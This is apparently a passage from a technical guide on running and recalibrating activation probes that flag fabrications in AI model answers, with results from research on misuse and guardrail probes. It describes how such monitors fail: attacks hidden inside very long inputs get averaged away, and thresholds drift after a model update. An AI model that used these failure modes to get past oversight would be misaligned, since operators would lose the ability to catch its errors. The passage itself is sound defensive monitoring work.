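Raising the threshold lowers the detector's recall, but it also reduces the number of alarms, and less tired reviewers may make up some or all of the loss by acting on more of the correct flags. In the earlier example of 10,000 statements with 500 fabrications, the LoRA probe flagged 360 fabrications and 950 sound statements at a 10% false positive rate. At 1%, it would flag about 160 fabrications and 95 sound statements, again assuming bell-shaped scores. Suppose reviewers act on 90% of the correct flags when most flags are correct, but on only 40% when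 most are false. They would catch about 144 fabrications at either threshold, but the lower one would give them about five times as many flags to review. The 90% and 40% are invented, and an operator would have to measure the real rates.

The evidence for sorting alerts into tiers by severity and for displaying them quietly is weaker. Penda did both, but the study tested the whole package, including the coaching, so we can't tell how much the colours contributed. The Seoul hospital's quiet messages had a lower override rate than most of the systems in Poly and colleagues' review, but hospitals differ in their patients, rules and ways of counting overrides. Overrides at the Seoul hospital also rose after a year. It would be sensible to combine both ideas by interrupting the lawyer only for a high-scoring citation in a document about to go to court, and marking the rest in the margin.

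Many researchers, including Poly and colleagues, recommend showing the reason for an alert, but there is little direct evidence that this reduces fatigue. Légat and colleagues cite a finding that doctors accept an allergy alert more readily when it names the exact drug the patient is allergic to. In Alabama, though, doctors overrode 98.7% of alerts for exact matches, about the same rate as for other alerts, so showing a reason may help only if people still read the alerts.

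Some experimental evidence supports planting test cases when real targets are rare. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that most attempts to make people more alert failed, but a series of short practice sessions with common targets and immediate feedback helped. People then missed fewer targets when they returned to searching for rare ones. Airports use a related method, inserting artificial images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage.

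An operator could similarly mix known fabrications into the reviewers' queue and tell them after each one that it was fabricated. This would take up some review time, and the planted cases would have to look like the model's real mistakes, or reviewers would learn to recognise the tests. But the operator could also use the planted cases to measure the share of fabrications that reviewers miss, which it needs to know to decide whether human review is worthwhile.

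## How can the threshold be kept right after deployment?

An operator has to keep measuring the detector because a threshold can become wrong even if no one changes it. In one test, a change of model raised a probe's false positive rate from 1% to 15% but barely affected its AUC. To catch such shifts, the operator needs to rescore a stored set of examples without fabrications after each update, and regularly grade a random sample of the answers that the detector did not flag.

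Three kinds of change can spoil a threshold:

- The base rate moves, because the model fabricates more or less often than it did when the operator chose the threshold.
- The inputs change. Users ask about new subjects or paste in longer documents, and the detector's scores shift.
- The developer updates the model, which then computes different activations for the same text, while the probe's weights stay as they were.

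### When the base rate changes

If only the base rate has moved, the operator can correct the scores with arithmetic. Let b₀ be the base rate in the calibration data and b₁ the new one:

new odds = old odds × [b₁ / (1 − b₁)] / [b₀ / (1 − b₀)]

Suppose a detector was calibrated at a base rate of 20%, and the base rate has since fallen to 2%. At calibration, a score of 0.5 meant that the odds of fabrication were 1. The base-rate odds have dropped from 0.25 to 0.0204, a ratio of 0.082. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives new odds of 0.082, or a probability of about 0.075, so more than nine in ten statements with this score are now sound.

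Suppose the system should abstain when the chance of fabrication reaches 10%. If the scores are not corrected, the change raises the right cut-off from 0.10 to 0.58. An operator who left it at 0.10 would withhold statements with a chance of fabrication as low as 0.9%.

*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) derives this correction from Bayes' rule. The correction assumes what *Shift Happens* (2021) calls prior probability shift, in which the classes become more or less common but the items within each class look the same as before. For a detector, this means fabricated and sound statements each keep the same spread of scores as before.

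That is plausible for a disease outbreak, the example in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021), because more people are ill but the symptoms are the same. It's less plausible for fabrications, because the errors that remain in a better model may be harder to detect.

The correction works well when the calibration set differs from real traffic only in its proportion of fabrications. This is common because fabrications are rare, so an operator may add extra ones, picked at random from the same traffic, until they make up half the set. The operator can then correct from 50% to the real base rate.

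The operator also needs to know the new base rate. If the recall r and the false positive rate f haven't changed, the share of statements flagged, q, gives an estimate:

b = (q − f) / (r − f)

With the LoRA probe's 72% recall and 10% false positive rate, a flag share of 11.2% implies a base rate of 2%. But if the false positive rate has risen to 11%, the same base rate produces a flag share of 12.2%, and the formula, still using 10%, overestimates the base rate at 3.6%. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) describes a more elaborate method that also works without new labels, but it requires calibrated scores. Grading a random sample is slower but much safer.

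### When the inputs change

The clearest evidence on changed inputs comes from Kramár and colleagues, whose cascade for detecting cyber misuse was described earlier. They trained most of their probes on short prompts and then tested them on very long ones. Some of these were ordinary coding requests with whole code repositories added, averaging more than 900,000 tokens. Others were short requests for help with attacks, hidden inside similar code.

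| How the probe combines its token scores | False alarms, short | False alarms, long | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.1% | 0.5% | 14% | 99% |
| Average with learned weights | 0.3% | 0% | 10% | 88% |
| Highest moving average | 1.0% | 14% | 11% | 2% |
| Sum of 20 separate maximum scores | 1.1% | 82% | 10% | 0% |
| Highest weighted average over any 10 tokens | 0.7% | 1.2% | 9% | 3% |

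All five probes seem usable on short prompts. On long ones, the first two miss nearly every attack, because a short harmful request hardly affects an average over a million tokens. The next two flag too many harmless prompts, because false alarms add up over a longer text.

A fabrication detector that scores whole responses could fail in the same two ways. If the operator tuned it on short answers, averaging the scores across a long memo might hide one invented citation, or nearly every long memo might trigger an alarm. The last row of the table shows that a better way of combining scores can fix most of this without long training examples. Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much.

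Kramár and colleagues deliberately chose their thresholds on data unlike the test data. For example, they chose thresholds using ordinary prompts unrelated to coding, then tested on ordinary prompts that were all about coding. This probably makes the probes look worse than a test on matching data would, but it better shows how they perform when traffic changes.

In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested a much easier case. Their probe reads a model's activations while it solves a maths problem and estimates the chance that the final answer will be right. If the estimate drops below a threshold, the system stops the model. They set the threshold on a random half of the test questions to reach a target abstention rate, then applied it to the other half. On average, the actual rate was within 1.2 percentage points of the target.

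So a modest calibration set can be large enough. But both halves had the same kind of question, the same model and about the same base rate, so the test didn't cover changes in any of these. The result also covers only the share of answers withheld, not recall or precision, so a system could withhold exactly 10% of its answers and still withhold the wrong ones.

Davidov and colleagues also found that a probe trained on school maths ranked answers to olympiad problems nearly as well as one trained on olympiad problems. One of their models got 87% of the school problems right but 16% of the olympiad ones, so a threshold chosen on the school problems would presumably withhold a very different share of the olympiad answers. Even the ranking doesn't always carry over. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) trained hallucination probes on trivia, maths and medical questions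 and found that transfer between substantially different datasets remained difficult.

Rathmayr and colleagues advise anyone whose base rate differs from that of their training data to set a new threshold. An operator should do the same for a new type of input, using graded examples of that type. If a legal research tool starts accepting whole contracts, its threshold for short questions is only a starting guess for contracts.

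### When the model is updated

A probe is trained on the activations of a particular model, so it may not work after that model is updated. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two small models, changed the models, and ran the old probes on the changed models' activations. The probes detected things like harmful requests and personal information, not fabrications.

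The loss in accuracy depended heavily on the type of update. Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, lowered AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1–3% of tests. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further, did so in 43–54%. When Duan retrained probes on the updated models, the new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. The information was evidently still in the activations, but the old probes' weights no longer matched it.

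There is less evidence for fabrication probes. The linear probe in TAPS worked after accuracy training, but only once it was refitted. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) reports that fine-tuning helped hallucination detectors that use only a model's output but had inconsistent effects on linear probes. Refitting a probe after fine-tuning is therefore sensible, but the operator still has to test the new probe.

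After a model update, a probe's threshold can be wrong even if its AUC has barely changed. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds for harmful-prompt probes at a 1% false positive rate, then replaced the model and changed nothing else. The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests and fell by more than half in one. AUC never changed by more than 0.0058.

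The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came from replacing the raw version of Mistral-7B with its chat version. In the earlier example of a service that writes a million responses a day, the same rise would increase false flags from 9,800 to about 148,000 a day.

AUC misses this because it depends only on how the scores rank. If sound items have bell-shaped scores, adding 1.3 standard deviations to every score takes the false positive rate from 1% to about 15% and leaves the ranking exactly as it was. (In the real updates, the spread of the scores often changed as well as the average.)

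Eight of the ten rises came from a first group of nine tests, where most updates turned a raw model into a chat model, a bigger change than most operators will face. In a second group, mostly updates between versions or training stages of chat models, three of nine thresholds moved this much. After only 25 steps of fine-tuning on safety conversations, the false positive rate at the worst-affected layer was 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times after the same amount of general training. Training a model to be more factual might disturb a fabrication probe in a similar way, but this is a guess.

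Shire and Kim easily repaired the false positive rate by running 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model and moving the threshold so that 1% of them scored above it. This brought the average rate to within 2% of its target in all nine tests of the first group. It didn't always restore recall. In the Mistral case, recall was 40% before the update and 35% after the threshold was moved.

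A set of 1,000 examples is rather small for this, because a 1% threshold then depends on the ten highest scores. By chance, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%. With 5,000, the range narrows to about 0.7% to 1.3%.

The operator can also fit a mathematical map from the new activations back to the old ones, which Duan recommends as the default repair. This needs no labels, and it restored AUC well in Duan's tests. But Shire and Kim found that it didn't reliably restore the false positive rate, so the operator would still have to check the threshold.

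After an update, then, an operator could proceed as follows:

1. Run stored sound examples through the new model and count how many cross the old threshold.
2. If the share has changed, reset the threshold.
3. Measure recall at the new threshold on examples known to be fabricated. If it has dropped a lot, refit the probe, because no threshold can repair a poor ranking.

Checking the threshold after a model change is harder for fabrication than for misuse. A prompt labelled harmless is still harmless with a new model, so the operator can reuse it. Stored answers came from the old model, and the new one will write different sentences and make different mistakes. Rescoring the old answers is a useful quick test, but the operator should also grade a fresh batch from the new model before relying on the result.

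If the probe runs on an observer, a separate model that reads the finished answer, the operator can change the writing model and leave the observer alone. The probe's weights then still match the observer's activations, though the inputs and the base rate may have changed. Replacing the observer requires a new probe, since each of Rathmayr and colleagues' probes is tied to one model, one layer and one level of numeric precision.

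### How an audit finds the misses

Suppose a service writes 1,000,000 responses in a month and its detector flags 10,000. Reviewers check all the flagged responses and find fabrications in 5,000, so precision is 50%. They can't calculate recall, because that depends on how many of the other 990,000 responses contain fabrications. Their results would be the same whether that number was 100 or 100,000.

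Monitoring only the flagged cases can make a worse detector look better. In the one test by Shire and Kim where the false positive rate fell sharply, recall also fell, from 74% to 37%. At those rates and a base rate of 2%, precision would rise from about 60% to 93%. Reviewers would see far fewer false alarms, but the detector would miss more than twice as many of its targets.

To measure recall, the operator has to grade a random sample of unflagged responses. If reviewers grade 2,000 and find 20 fabrications, or 1%, that would suggest the detector missed about 9,900 fabrications among all 990,000 unflagged responses.

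| | Flagged | Not flagged (estimated) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 5,000 | 9,900 | 14,900 |
| Sound | 5,000 | 980,100 | 985,100 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is 5,000 out of 14,900, or about 34%. The audit also gives a base rate of 1.5% and a false positive rate of 0.5%, so it provides the numbers needed for the corrections above.

The estimate is uncertain because it depends on only 20 fabrications. A 95% confidence interval for the fabrication rate among unflagged responses runs from about 0.6% to 1.5%, or roughly 6,000 to 15,000 misses, which puts recall between 25% and 45%. Grading 10,000 responses and finding 100 fabrications would narrow the range for recall to between 29% and 38%. At five minutes per response, the grading would take 833 hours instead of 167.

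If none of the 2,000 were fabricated, the operator could be 95% confident that the detector had missed fewer than about 1,500 fabrications, and therefore that its recall was at least 77%.

Grading errors can distort the estimate of recall as well as the base rate. If reviewers wrongly mark 0.5% of sound responses as fabricated, about 10 of the 20 fabrications they report are mistakes, and the true recall is about 50%. A second person can check those 20 in little time. If reviewers instead overlook a fifth of the fabrications, the detector has missed more than they counted, and recall is about 29%. Detecting this error requires a second review of responses that the first reviewer passed, or planted examples with known errors.

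An operator can sample more heavily just below the threshold, where unflagged responses are most likely to be fabricated, as long as every response has some chance of selection. Otherwise the audit would miss errors that the detector scores as safe, which are the ones the operator knows least about. The operator then has to weight each fabrication found by the inverse of its chance of selection. If reviewers grade one in 100 responses from one group and one in 1,000 from another, a fabrication found in the first group counts as 100 and one in the second as 1,000.

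An operator that uses a statistical guarantee to limit selective risk also needs a fresh audit, because the guarantee depends on new cases resembling the calibration set.

### What to log

The share of responses flagged each day is the easiest thing to chart. A sudden jump is a good reason to investigate, but a steady share is weak evidence that the detector is still performing well. Suppose recall stays at 50%, the base rate falls from 2% to 1%, and the false positive rate rises from 1% to 1.5%. The detector still flags about 2% of responses, but precision has fallen from 51% to 25%.

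To find out what changed, the operator needs a record of each response with:

- the detector's raw score, including for responses it didn't flag, and the threshold in force at the time;
- the versions of the model, the probe and any observer, along with the numeric precision and the prompt template, since a change to any of these can shift the scores;
- the length, language and subject of the input, and whether the system searched, so that the operator can compare error rates between groups;
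- what the system did about a flag, and what the reviewer or user did next;
- for audited responses, the chance of selection, each reviewer's grade and the evidence behind it.

The operator also needs to keep the full text of the graded examples. Old scores alone are no use after an update, because the new model has to be run on the text again to produce new activations. For a lawyer's memos, this means storing confidential material, so the operator should get permission, keep only as many examples as the checks require, and replace them as the traffic changes.
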